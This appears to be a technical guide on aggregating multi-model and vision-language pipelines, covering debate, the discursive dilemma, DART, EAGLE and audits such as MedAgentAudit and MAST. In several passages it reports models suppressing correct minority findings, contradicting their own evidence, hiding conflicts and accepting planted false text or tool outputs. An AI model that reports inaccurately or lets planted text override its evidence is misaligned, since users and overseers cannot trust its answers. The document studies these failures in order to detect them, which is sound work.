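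After reading the other reviews, the models gave ratings that were closer to each other but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's report on the study, *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026). The shared errors persisted into the final decision. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the scores.

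Shared errors can reach an aggregator at the decision stage. When nine models acting as area chairs read AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of that difference is expected because the conference made its decisions after reading the same human reviews. For one paper the conference had rejected, all nine models recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but a majority recommended rejection after reading the human reviews.

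Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, and human panels converge too. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reviewers seldom changed their scores, and moved toward their co-reviewers when they did. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion within each committee barely increased agreement between them. In a study of grant reviewers, members of the same panel agreed more after discussion, while different panels agreed less. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence of accuracy for people as well as for models.

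### When debate is worth its cost

The four-agent teams in the expert study needed at least 24 model calls per question, and every agent processed the growing conversation again each time it responded. A builder can avoid most of this computation by running a debate only when the first reports disagree. Debate adds little information when identical agents already agree, although their unanimous reports can still be wrong.

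Debate is most likely to protect a correct finding when the specialist who made it can show the others something they can check, such as a calculation or a crop of the photograph. If the text specialist attaches a legible picture of the sign, the object specialist can read it and correct its own account of the shop. If the text specialist can only repeat that the sign says "closed", the others have to weigh that claim against their own impressions, and the evidence on lone correct agents suggests that the text specialist may give way. Each participant should also know what the others examined, since that information halved the shortfall in the student election.

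The judge has to be able to reject every answer. In experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, two GPT-5 debaters each argued for a solution before a judge. When both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict in 11% of cases after a debate, compared with 62% when it read arguments without back-and-forth. They think that two confident opponents answering each other's objections make it seem that one of them must be right.

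The system should keep the specialists' first reports and pass them to the aggregator along with the revised ones. Otherwise, if a specialist withdraws a finding during the debate, the aggregator never sees it, and an engineer who reads only the final reports would think the specialist never made it. With both versions, the aggregator can examine the point of disagreement directly, much as AgentAuditor compares solutions where they diverge.

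A builder can test whether debate is worth keeping by running questions with known answers through four setups: the best single model, a merge of the specialists' first reports, a merge after each specialist has reconsidered alone, and a merge after debate. Counting the correct findings that specialists abandoned and the wrong ones they corrected will show whether the exchange itself justifies the extra calls. If specialists answer different sub-questions, the count has to cover each partial finding, because debate can remove evidence that a later question would need without changing the final answers to the test questions.

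## Handling findings that contradict each other

Some of the specialists' findings may still conflict when they reach the aggregator, even if the specialists have debated them. A conflict is useful because it shows where to look for a mistake, but an aggregator can easily hide it in fluent prose.

Two reports conflict if the text specialist reads the shop's sign as "open for stocktaking" and a second OCR program reads it as "closed for stocktaking". The aggregator can detect this by comparing the reports, but it needs the photograph to tell which is correct. If the text specialist misreads the sign and no other module reads it, the report conflicts with the image, but comparing reports won't reveal the mistake. A conclusion can also conflict with findings in the same answer, as in "A sign mentions stocktaking, but the shop is open", which a reader can spot without the photograph. *Agent-X*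 (2025), a test of agents that use visual tools, describes a model from the InternVL family that followed the required format but contradicted its own earlier steps.

### A contradiction without a careless module

An answer can contradict the findings it is based on even if every module reasons correctly. Suppose a notice applies only if its date is current and it concerns this building. Three judges, such as three models, examine both conditions.

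| | Is the date current? | Does it concern this building? | Does the notice apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. An aggregator that reports the majority view on each question would write that the notice is current and concerns this building but does not apply.

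Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it isn't limited to majority voting. No rule can guarantee a consistent result if it produces an answer to every question, gives all judges equal weight and treats all questions the same way. The usual solution is to treat the questions differently, either by voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them, or by voting only on the conclusion.

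The choice of method affects accuracy. The table shows how often each method is right if each judge has an independent 80% chance of being right about each condition.

| Actual situation | Deciding by premises | Deciding by conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one condition holds | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither condition holds | 98.9% | 99.5% |

To recognise a valid notice, a judge must be right about both conditions, which happens only 64% of the time. Voting on the premises lets judge B's correct reading of the date count even if B is wrong about the building. The two methods give different answers only when the votes split as they do for judges A, B and C. This happens in 9.8% of cases if both conditions hold, and in 2.5% if only one does. If every invalid notice fails exactly one condition, voting on the premises is more accurate overall when more than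 about one notice in five is valid. A pipeline builder may still prefer to vote on the conclusion if wrongly applying a notice does much more harm than missing one.

Deciding by premises also takes more work because the builder has to write down the conditions and how they combine. A forgotten condition, such as the notice applying only in the morning, can make the conclusion wrong even when every premise is right. Voting on the conclusion avoids this work, but it doesn't produce a reason for the decision. Judges B and C, for example, both reject the notice, but each accepts the condition that the other denies.

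If one specialist checks the date and another checks the building, the pipeline already decides by premises, so the dilemma cannot arise. It becomes possible when several modules assess the same conditions, for example after a debate. A simple safeguard is to have ordinary code derive the conclusion from the accepted premises, so that the aggregator cannot accept both premises and then output a conclusion that contradicts them.

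### When a text report contradicts the picture

Giving the aggregator the photograph does not ensure that it will reject a false report. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten vision-language models an image, a question and a short passage that supported a wrong answer, and warned them that the text might contain errors. The table shows results for five of the models on questions about scanned documents. When a model's answer from the text alone differs from its answer from the image alone, text preference is the share of answers that match the text-only answer, out of those that match either one.

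| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy, image and false text | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0% | 84.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5% | 57.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 38.2% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 64.0% | 15.1% | 82.7% |

Qwen2-VL-7B was the best of the ten at reading the documents, but it still lost 33 points when false text accompanied them. All of these models are now old, and they differ so much that a builder has to test the particular model that will serve as aggregator.

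Instructions had little effect. On everyday photographs, telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average text preference from 16.8% to 14.2%. Deng and colleagues tested input order only on Phi-3.5, which preferred text more when the text came before the image.

Training worked much better. Fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with correct text and some with false or irrelevant text, raised its accuracy with false text from 28.7% to 71.3%. Its accuracy with correct text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so the training also made it reject or misuse some text that would have helped.

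Some models have the opposite bias. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often failed to report what a caption stated when the image showed something else. In the same experiments, the models' internal activity carried information about whether the image and caption agreed. A conflict may therefore be detectable from a model's internal activity even if its answer doesn't mention one.

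Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation for both biases. They gave four small open models 2,765 questions for which a passage and an image supported different answers, then blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees. They predicted each model's choice with a formula:

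s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here s is the log odds that the model prefers the text's answer to the image's. The evidence from the text, e_T, and from the image, e_V, is measured by giving the model only that input, and π₀ is its preference with neither input. The weights β_T and β_V measure how strongly the model relies on each kind of evidence when it has both.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one damaged input and tested them on cases with damage to both. The formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. A rule that followed the more confident source accounted for much less, so the models seem to blend the two sources.

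With undamaged inputs, the text supplied on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, depending on the model and the type of picture. Barua and colleagues attribute this partly to the test itself, in which the passage states the answer but the model has to interpret the image. A model can therefore follow the text even if it gives more weight to images, as Qwen3.5-4B did on photographs of real-world scenes.

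Some invented numbers show what this means for the shop. Suppose the text specialist misreads the sign as "open for stocktaking", which gives evidence of 4 for "open", while the photograph gives evidence of 2 for "closed". If the weights are 0.6 for text and 1 for the image, and the aggregator has no prior preference, then

s = 0.6 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 0.4

and the aggregator chooses "open" with a probability of about 60%. If blur halves the evidence from the photograph, the probability rises to about 80%. If the photograph stays sharp and the specialist reports that the first word is hard to read, which might halve the evidence from the text, it falls to about 31%.

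On scanned documents, mild blur was enough to make Qwen3.5-4B switch from the answer in the image to the answer in the text. A text specialist is also most likely to misread a sign that is small or blurred, so the aggregator most needs to check the photograph when the sign is hardest to read. A sharper crop of the sign should help more than another copy of the whole photograph.

Warning a model to distrust a specialist only partly protects it from the specialist's errors. In one *ToolGate* experiment, a visual agent received a false message that a detector had found no trace of an object plainly in the picture. The agent's probability that the object was visible fell to 0.142, compared with 0.993 after a true message. Instructing the agent to distrust tool outputs that contradicted what it saw raised the probability only to 0.461, so on average it still leaned towards denying the object was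 there.

### Calling a tool to settle a disagreement

*DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement to decide when to gather more evidence. Three agents, each a vision-language model of 7 to 8 billion parameters, answer a question about an image. Another model reads their answers and reasoning, identifies what they disagree about and chooses from seven tools, including OCR, object detection and spatial reasoning. A scoring model then gives each agent a 1 for each tool output the agent agrees with and a 0 for each one it doesn't, and averages the results. The agents answer again after seeing the tool outputs, the scores and each other's answers. Finally, an aggregator selects one of the new answers.

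In one example, agents had to say when parking enforcement has its days off. Only one agent gave the right answer, "weekends", at first. The OCR tool then read "M-F 9am-6pm" on the meter, and the other agents corrected themselves. A majority vote on the first answers could not have selected the right one.

DART scored 68.9% on A-OKVQA, compared with 65.5% for a debate among the same models with a judge. On MMMU the scores were 65.5% and 63.1%, and on NaturalBench, a set of deliberately difficult pairs of images and questions, they were 82.5% and 81.3%. The table shows the A-OKVQA scores when Sivakumaran and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the system.

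| Version of DART | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 68.9% |
| Majority vote instead of the aggregator | 67.9% |
| No agreement scores | 67.8% |
| No tool outputs or agreement scores | 65.7% |
| Three copies of one model as the agents | 65.3% |
| No discussion after the tool calls | 62.5% |

The tools added about 3 points, but only if the agents could discuss and revise their answers afterwards. Without that discussion, the system did barely better than its best agent alone, which scored 61.3%, probably because the right answer was often missing from the agents' findings and the aggregator could not select it.

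Three copies of one model disagreed an average of 0.49 times per question, compared with 1.32 times for three different models. The copies therefore gave the system fewer reasons to call a tool, and if all the agents share a misreading, the system may not call one at all.

Giving the aggregator the first answers as well as the revised ones lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 68.5%, a difference of about five of the 1,135 questions. This is weak evidence against keeping the first answers.

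### If the tool is wrong

DART relies heavily on its tools being right. Its discussion prompt instructs agents to take tool information "as factual unless you truly notice something wrong with the expert info". The prompt for the model that chooses the tools describes the OCR tool as one that "can correctly read all text in an image", which no OCR program can do. If the tool misreads a shop's "closed" sign as "open", the agents that read it correctly get an agreement score of 0, and an agent that made the same mistake gets a 1. All the agents then see these scores before answering again.

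Sivakumaran and colleagues did not test DART with deliberately false tool outputs. The results from *ToolGate* suggest that agents would often accept them, and that the exception for noticing "something wrong" would catch only some of them. The agreement scores are also a poor guide to accuracy. They differed from the agents' accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points, compared with 39 for the agents' own stated confidence.

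Results on three-dimensional medical scans suggest a similar risk. With a medical model added to its tools, DART averaged 57.8%, compared with 56.4% for its best agent alone. But on questions about abnormalities, DART scored 55.9%, while that agent scored 60.0% and a debate with a judge scored 61.2%. Poor advice from a tool could explain the lower score on abnormalities, although the published results do not separate it from other causes.

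Telling agents to believe a tool makes sense only if, on the questions they disagree about, the tool is right more often than they would be without it. Those questions are probably harder than average, so a builder should measure the tool's accuracy on them separately. An OCR program that reads 95% of all shop signs correctly might read only 60% correctly when the agents disagree about the sign.

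### Comparing where the agents looked

*Seeing Before Agreeing* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses no external tools and has each agent show its evidence. In a pilot study, three models answered 300 questions about images and drew boxes around the regions that supported their answers. When they agreed on the answer and their boxes overlapped, the answer was right in 92 of 107 cases (86.0%). When they agreed but marked different regions, it was right in 66 of 85 (77.6%). When they disagreed, a majority vote was right in 57 of 108 (52.8%).

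With so few questions, the gap between the two kinds of agreement could be due to chance. Overlapping boxes also don't guarantee a correct answer. In 15 of the 107 cases, all three agents looked at the same place and were still wrong.

The EAGLE system first decides what sort of evidence a question needs, such as one object, two related objects, the whole scene or an exact piece of text. Each agent then gives an answer, one or more boxes and a short claim about what the boxes show. For two agents' evidence to match, every box from one must overlap a box from the other, and a small language model must judge the agents' claims compatible. Two boxes count as overlapping if their shared area is more than 40% of the total area they cover.

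EAGLE stops if the agents all give the same answer and their evidence matches. Otherwise, the agents look at the image again. They can see each other's answers, boxes and claims, but are instructed to use these "as visual references, not as authority". If they still disagree, the system considers only the answers whose supporters have matching evidence, and picks the one with the most votes. If no answer qualifies, it uses an ordinary vote.

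In one example, three agents answered a question about the colour of a backpack. Two said "gray", while the third said "white" because its box included a nearby white chair. After seeing the others' boxes, the third agent looked again and corrected itself. The boxes showed the source of its mistake, which the answer "white" alone would not have done.

Across six benchmarks, EAGLE averaged 72.7%, compared with 70.2% for DART and 69.6% for a debate followed by a vote. EAGLE made 4.1 calls to the main models per question, while DART made 5.3. All the methods used the same three agents, but Wang and colleagues ran DART with their own versions of its prompts. On V*Bench, a test of finding small details, every method except one scored between 22% and 33%, and one of EAGLE's agents alone scored slightly higher than EAGLE. The published example from that benchmark has four options, so most of these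 scores are not far above guessing.

The complete system averaged 80.7% on four of the benchmarks. Without boxes, it averaged 77.5%, slightly below the 78.0% that debate with a vote scored on the same four. Leaving out the step that decides what evidence to look for also lowered the average to 77.5%. Replacing the final evidence check with a vote lowered the complete system's average by only 1.4 points, so most of the benefit came before the final decision. A single round of revision worked best.

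EAGLE can show whether the agents are describing the same thing. It uses no tools, so a tool error can't mislead it, but it also can't get an independent reading when all the agents misread the same blurred word. DART can call a tool to get a new reading from outside the group. A pipeline could combine the two methods by asking the agents for bounding boxes first and calling a tool only if they disagree about the same region. None of the experiments described here tested this combination.

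### A procedure for conflicting reports

A builder can apply these findings without adopting either system. The aggregator, or a separate step before it, first splits the reports into individual claims and records the source of each. For the shop, the record might look like this.

| Claim | Source | Region of the photo | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lights are on | Object specialist | Window of the centre shop | None |
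| The sign reads "open for stocktaking" | Text specialist | Door of the centre shop | With the second reading |
| The sign reads "closed for stocktaking" | Second OCR program | Door of the centre shop | With the text specialist |
| The street is busy | Scene specialist | Foreground | None |

The next step is to mark pairs of claims that cannot both be true. "The lights are on" and "closed for stocktaking" are compatible. Two different readings are also compatible if they come from signs on different doors, so the record needs a region for each claim. A single conflict score for the whole set of reports, like GAM-Agent's, cannot show which claims need checking. A language model can mark the pairs, but it will make mistakes, so a person should check a sample.

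The system then returns to the source for each conflict that could change the answer. It should send a sharp crop of the disputed region to a module that runs on a different model and has not seen either reading, and ask an open question such as "What does this sign say?" Showing the earlier readings first would make the module more likely to follow the text instead of the image.

A closer view of an image doesn't make every model more accurate. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu et al., 2026) tested eight models on pictures edited to contradict common expectations, for instance by changing the number of wings on a bird. The models were given either a crop or an enlarged view of the relevant region. The better of the two raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, from 46.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8 points, from 46.6%. For six open models, the better view changed accuracy by between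 −5.7 and +0.5 points. The test was harder than most real questions because the prompts deliberately mentioned the usual expectation. But it was easier in another way, because the regions were chosen with knowledge of the right target, while a real pipeline may crop the wrong part.

On test questions with known answers, the builder can also check whether the system resolved each conflict correctly. The checking prompt in *OpenVLHarness* (2026) distinguishes a wrong tool output from a correct one that the agent ignored or could not use. Its rule "Never assume a tool was right just because the agent believed it" suits any such check.

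If the conflict remains after another look, the answer should state it, for example, "I can't tell whether the shop is open. The sign on its door mentions stocktaking, but one reading is 'open' and another is 'closed', and the photo is too blurred to settle it." The user then knows that a clearer photo of the door or a phone call to the shop would answer the question. Both "The shop is open" and "The shop may or may not be open" would hide the conflict.

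## Tracing a wrong answer to the step that caused it

When an answer includes a note about an unresolved conflict, the user can see where the trouble is. But most wrong answers look just like right ones, so the builder has to work out afterwards which module to repair. To do that, the builder needs questions with known answers, complete logs and a way to rerun part of the pipeline.

### What to log and what to rerun

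The log should contain every module's full input as well as its output. Without the inputs, the builder can't compare what the text specialist wrote with what the aggregator received, and so can't detect information lost between the two modules.

The builder also needs a correct answer for each partial finding. For the shop, someone has to record the text on the sign and note that it determines the answer. With those labels, the builder can score each specialist on its own findings and separately score the aggregator on the questions where it received the decisive finding.

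Logs show where a correct finding was lost, but not how the pipeline would have answered if it had been kept. To test this, the builder replaces one module's output with a correct one, changes nothing else and reruns the later steps. If the aggregator now answers "closed", the original report caused the error. If it still answers "open", a better text specialist would not have corrected this answer. The replacement should match the format and length of the specialist's usual reports. The builder should also rerun the unaltered pipeline a few times, because some answers change by chance.

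The builder should then give the same questions to the best specialist, asking it for the final answer directly, and to one strong model with the original source. For one run, the builder should also replace the aggregator with a fixed rule, such as the one about closure notices on the shop's own door. If the rule does as well as the aggregator, the builder can remove the aggregator's model call.

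### A worked audit of 200 answers

Suppose a builder runs the shop pipeline on 200 photographs and gets 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The aggregator sees the reports but not the photographs. For each wrong answer, the builder looks for the last place where the decisive finding appeared. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Last place the correct finding appeared | Wrong answers | What to repair |
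|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (absent finding) | 33 | The specialists |
| The specialist's output, but not the aggregator's input | 9 | The interface |
| The aggregator's input, but not its answer | 14 | The aggregator |
| The answer, whose conclusion contradicts it | 4 | The aggregator |

Apart from lucky guesses, a perfect aggregator could correct at most 14 + 4 = 18 of the 60 wrong answers, raising accuracy from 70% to 79%. The other 42 would stay wrong because the decisive finding never reached the aggregator. Giving the aggregator the photographs would raise this limit.

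Repairing the specialists so that they produce the 33 absent findings would not correct all 33 answers either. Suppose 118 of the right answers came from a correct finding that the aggregator used, and the other 22 were helpful overrides. The specialists then produced the decisive finding in 118 + 9 + 14 + 4 = 145 cases, and it led to a right answer in 118 of them, or 81%. If the new findings led to right answers at the same rate, 33 of them would add about 27 right answers. The first failure on a question can hide a later one, so the builder has to rerun the pipeline and not just count rows in the table.

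Making the aggregator always follow its specialists, the obvious fix for harmful overrides, would recover 18 correct answers but lose the 22 that helpful overrides now produce.

| Change | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 140 (70%) |
| Aggregator always follows the specialists | 136 (68%) |
| Interface loses nothing | About 148 (74%) |
| Perfect aggregator, same reports | At most 158 (79%) |
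| Specialists produce the 33 absent findings | About 167 (83%) |

The gap between 18 and 22 could easily be due to chance, so this builder would need more photographs before deciding whether the aggregator overrides too often. The other rows are clearer. If a single model given the photographs answers 150 correctly, repairing the interface alone won't make the pipeline worth keeping, but better specialists might.

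In practice absent findings can make up an even larger share of the mistakes, as they did in the AgentAuditor experiments.

### Counting repairs and harm in a line of modules

Barrak (2025) automated part of this procedure in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result and gives the final answer. All 673 questions were multiple choice, so a program could compare each module's answer with the correct one. A repair occurs when a module corrects the previous module's wrong answer, and a harm occurs when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. These correspond to helpful and harmful overrides.

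Barrak tried eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Executor: repair | Executor: harm | Critic: repair | Critic: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |

Repairs outnumbered harms in every role, which is encouraging for designs where a later module checks an earlier one. Barrak also concludes that Claude is the best executor and GPT-4o a risky but rewarding critic, but the table only weakly supports these conclusions.

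The percentages are shares of all questions, including those the previous module had already answered correctly. They also seem to cover only AGIEval, the exam-question benchmark among the three, because all twelve correspond to whole numbers of questions there and not in the full set. If so, Claude made 79 repairs as executor. At least 55 of them must have corrected GPT-4o, which was wrong on 40% of AGIEval questions as planner. As executor, Gemini never came after GPT-4o, so it had far fewer mistakes to repair. It would be fairer to divide repairs by the number of wrong answers a module received, and harms by the number of right answers it received.

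Another problem is that Barrak's program attributes the failure to the planner whenever all three modules answer wrongly, even if none of the three models could have answered the question. Barrak's finding that most unrecoverable failures start with the planner therefore follows partly from this rule. Rerunning the question with a correct plan given to the executor would separate the planner's influence from the question's difficulty.

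Three Gemini modules in a row also did only slightly better than Gemini alone. They answered three more AGIEval questions correctly, two more on the logic benchmark LogiQA, and no more on the programming questions.

### What an audit of medical pipelines found

*MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit covered here. It ran six systems that imitate a team of doctors (ColaCare, MAC, HealthcareAgent, MDAgents, MedAgents and ReConcile) on 14,400 cases. Half the cases were text questions from medical exams and research abstracts, and half were questions about pathology slides or radiology images. Within each run, every module used the same model, such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

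A separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash checked each step for ten kinds of failure. Two concern reading the case: inventing or misreading facts, and ignoring the image or other required input. Four concern discussion: recruiting the wrong specialty, giving only generic advice, repeating initial opinions, and leaving conflicts unresolved. The last four occur when the system merges opinions: suppressing a correct minority opinion, authority bias, ignoring contradictions in the reasoning, and self-contradiction between rounds. Authority bias means accepting a claim because of the speaker's role or scholarly wording, without checking it against the case.

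| Failure | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict left unresolved, share of cases | 7.5% | 11.2% |
| Correct minority suppressed, share of checks | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Authority bias, share of cases | Under 25% in each set | 41.3% to 47.6%, depending on the set |

Self-contradiction affected 18.5% of the cases where the auditor could compare rounds, and 26.9% in one radiology set. In one text case, the aggregator read the same study findings as supporting answer A in the first round and answer C in the second.

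In one clear case of authority bias, two specialists looking at a pelvic scan kept answer A, but the aggregator gave more weight to the report labelled "Radiology" and answered B. Role labels are easy to add, and in these systems the "radiologist" was the same model as the other specialists. A builder can test for this bias by swapping the labels on two reports and checking whether the answer changes.

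The low rate for suppressed minorities is calculated over every check at a merging step, and most of those checks probably had no correct minority to suppress. Someone building an aggregator needs the share of correct minorities that lost, which would be higher. The rate per check also rose from under 4% in the first round to between 17% and 19% in later ones. But most of these systems continue only while their modules disagree, so later rounds contain harder cases, and the rise doesn't prove that extra rounds cause more suppression.

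The current audit has no category for information lost in synthesis, but an earlier version, which covered 3,600 cases, did. Loss of key correct information made up 1.7% of the failures that version identified, compared with 5.9% for suppressed minority opinions and 16.5% for misread images. The earlier version also proposed a useful check for the interfaces between steps, which involves listing the facts needed for the diagnosis and recording which are still present after each step.

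Some failures began when the system selected its specialists. On the pathology questions, the systems that choose their own specialists chose unsuitable ones in 78.7% of the assignments checked. For one slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist. An audit that starts with the specialists' reports would record the missing finding but not the poor selection that caused it.

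The published results add up to an accuracy of 73.7% for single models on these questions and between 70.2% and 74.3% for the six systems. Gu and colleagues point out that a unanimous answer can look like several opinions agreeing when the later modules have only repeated the first. Repetition occurred in 98.4% of cases, although a single instance was enough for a case to count.

### A list for other kinds of pipeline

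*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, sorted into three groups.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Coordination between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
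| Checking the result | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking wrongly |

Several entries concern long conversations and won't arise when specialists report only once. "Withholding information" corresponds to information lost in the specialist's report or at the interface, and "ignoring another agent's input" corresponds to many harmful overrides. An aggregator that states a finding and then concludes the opposite resembles an agent that acts against its own reasoning.

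A label of this kind describes an error without proving that the error caused the wrong answer. For example, an aggregator may ignore a report on the busy street but answer wrongly only because the text specialist misread the sign. The list is most useful for sorting logs before the builder chooses which outputs to replace and rerun.

### Planting errors to see how far they spread

Some researchers plant errors because waiting for natural ones is slow. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions, for this purpose in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They run each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and keep everything else the same.

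The accuracy results come from tests on HotpotQA, using three Qwen models of 9 to 122 billion parameters in six arrangements, including a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. Mean accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the same false information reached every module through the shared input, compared with about 2 to 4 points when it reached only one module. In the second case, the other modules still had clean input and could often compensate.

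Shared sources are therefore the best place to start checking. A wrong caption that all three shop specialists receive is far more dangerous than one specialist's mistake, as long as the others could catch that mistake. But only the text specialist reads the sign, so a planted error in its report could do much more harm than the 2 to 4 points suggest.

Robustness also depended on how the modules were arranged, and the arrangement that was more accurate on clean questions was much less robust. With shared false information, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when every module could communicate with every other, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with feedback rounds.

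Yu and colleagues also tried to locate a faulty module. Picking the one whose performance dropped most often fails, because a module can do badly just by receiving bad input. They subtract the drop that the earlier modules would explain:

unexplained drop = own drop − sum of (weight × drop of each module that feeds it)

Suppose the text specialist's score drops by 0.5 and the aggregator's by 0.6, and the link between them has a weight of 0.9, estimated from past runs. The specialist's drop accounts for 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the aggregator's drop, which leaves 0.15 unexplained. All 0.5 of the specialist's own drop is unexplained, so the specialist is the more likely cause, even though the aggregator's score fell further.

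In tests where the researchers disabled one known module, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for the largest raw drop. False alarms fell from 23% to 5%. In a separate test, disabling modules cut accuracy from the intact system's 32% to about 17%. Restoring the original prompt of the one module the method selected raised accuracy to 31%.

A disabled module is a severe fault, however, and a real pipeline is more likely to have several mild ones. Planted errors can also be easier to reject than natural ones, as the experiments with upstream messages showed. A builder should use these artificial faults to find weak points, then confirm them on mistakes from the pipeline's own logs.

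### When the judge makes the mistake

Reading 14,400 logs by hand is impractical, so most large audits use a language model as a judge. Rodrigues (2026) describes a serious failure of this method in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. In that study, three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. An automatic judge flagged every statement that contradicted one of six facts about the trip.

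When the agents could read each other's outputs, the share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 to 0.554. But when a planner pointed out that the booking record listed Lisbon while the task said Barcelona, the judge counted this report of the error as a hallucination. The first version of the paper, in June 2026, had attributed a similar rise in earlier runs to contamination, meaning that one agent's error had spread to the others, but such a rise can also come from agents reporting errors.

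In October, Rodrigues had three other models re-score 1,832 saved outputs from the later runs. For each fact they recorded whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed one to another source, gave the correct value or didn't mention it. The change in the old score then splits into two parts:

change in wrong values mentioned = change in wrong values asserted + change in wrong values attributed

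On the new judges' labels, mentions rose by 0.200 and attributed values by 0.220. Asserted values fell by 0.021, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the 50 outputs in which teammates had seen the booking agent's error, 49 attributed the wrong city to someone else and one gave only the correct city. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim.

The correction is limited because no person has yet checked the new labels and the task prompt asked agents to flag discrepancies. In 40 new trials per condition, asserted errors fell by 0.051 when two judges had to agree, but rose by 0.016 when either judge was enough. A small amount of error propagation remains possible, though far below the original 0.265. The rise in attributed values persisted without the requests to report conflicts.

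The original judge would take points off an aggregator's answer for saying "one reading of the sign is 'open' and another is 'closed'", so tuning the prompt to raise that judge's scores would lead the aggregator to hide conflicts. The four labels need no more calls than the simple question, and the whole October re-score cost $2.71. The re-score was possible only because the later runs had saved the full outputs. The June runs saved just the judge's summaries, so nobody can re-score them.

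A score can also improve because a model has dropped correct material. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of two or three models and tracked individual claims from one model to the next. In the longer chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The changes to individual claims show how both could happen. The next model corrected or weakened 54.6% of the claims and made 7.3% worse, but it deleted or "overcorrected" another 15.2%, for instance by distorting a true statement. Jamshidi and colleagues also scored claims partly by their similarity to a list of reference facts, so leaving out a true but unlisted detail could improve the score. An aggregator that drops every unusual finding would do well on such a measure. To guard against this, an evaluation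 can count the correct findings that the aggregator keeps.

Judges are also better at some questions than others. When Yu and colleagues compared their chosen judge with two stronger models, agreement was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucinations, where 1 is perfect. Builders want to know whether an aggregator is faithful to its sources, but judgments of faithfulness were less stable, even when the same strong model judged twice with different prompts.

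In the medical audit, six clinicians reviewed 400 of the automatic auditor's decisions, with three clinicians on each. The majority rejected 48 of the 200 steps flagged as failures and found 6 failures among the 200 unflagged steps. For authority bias, they rejected 7 of 20 flags. If that share held for all authority-bias flags, authority bias would occur in about 19% of cases instead of the reported 28.8%.

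Missed failures could push the rate back up. The clinicians found no authority bias in the 20 unflagged steps they read for it, but 20 steps are too few to rule out a 10% miss rate. For a rare failure such as a suppressed minority, a few misses per hundred unflagged steps could outnumber the failures the judge catches. People checking an automatic judge therefore need to read more unflagged steps than flagged ones.
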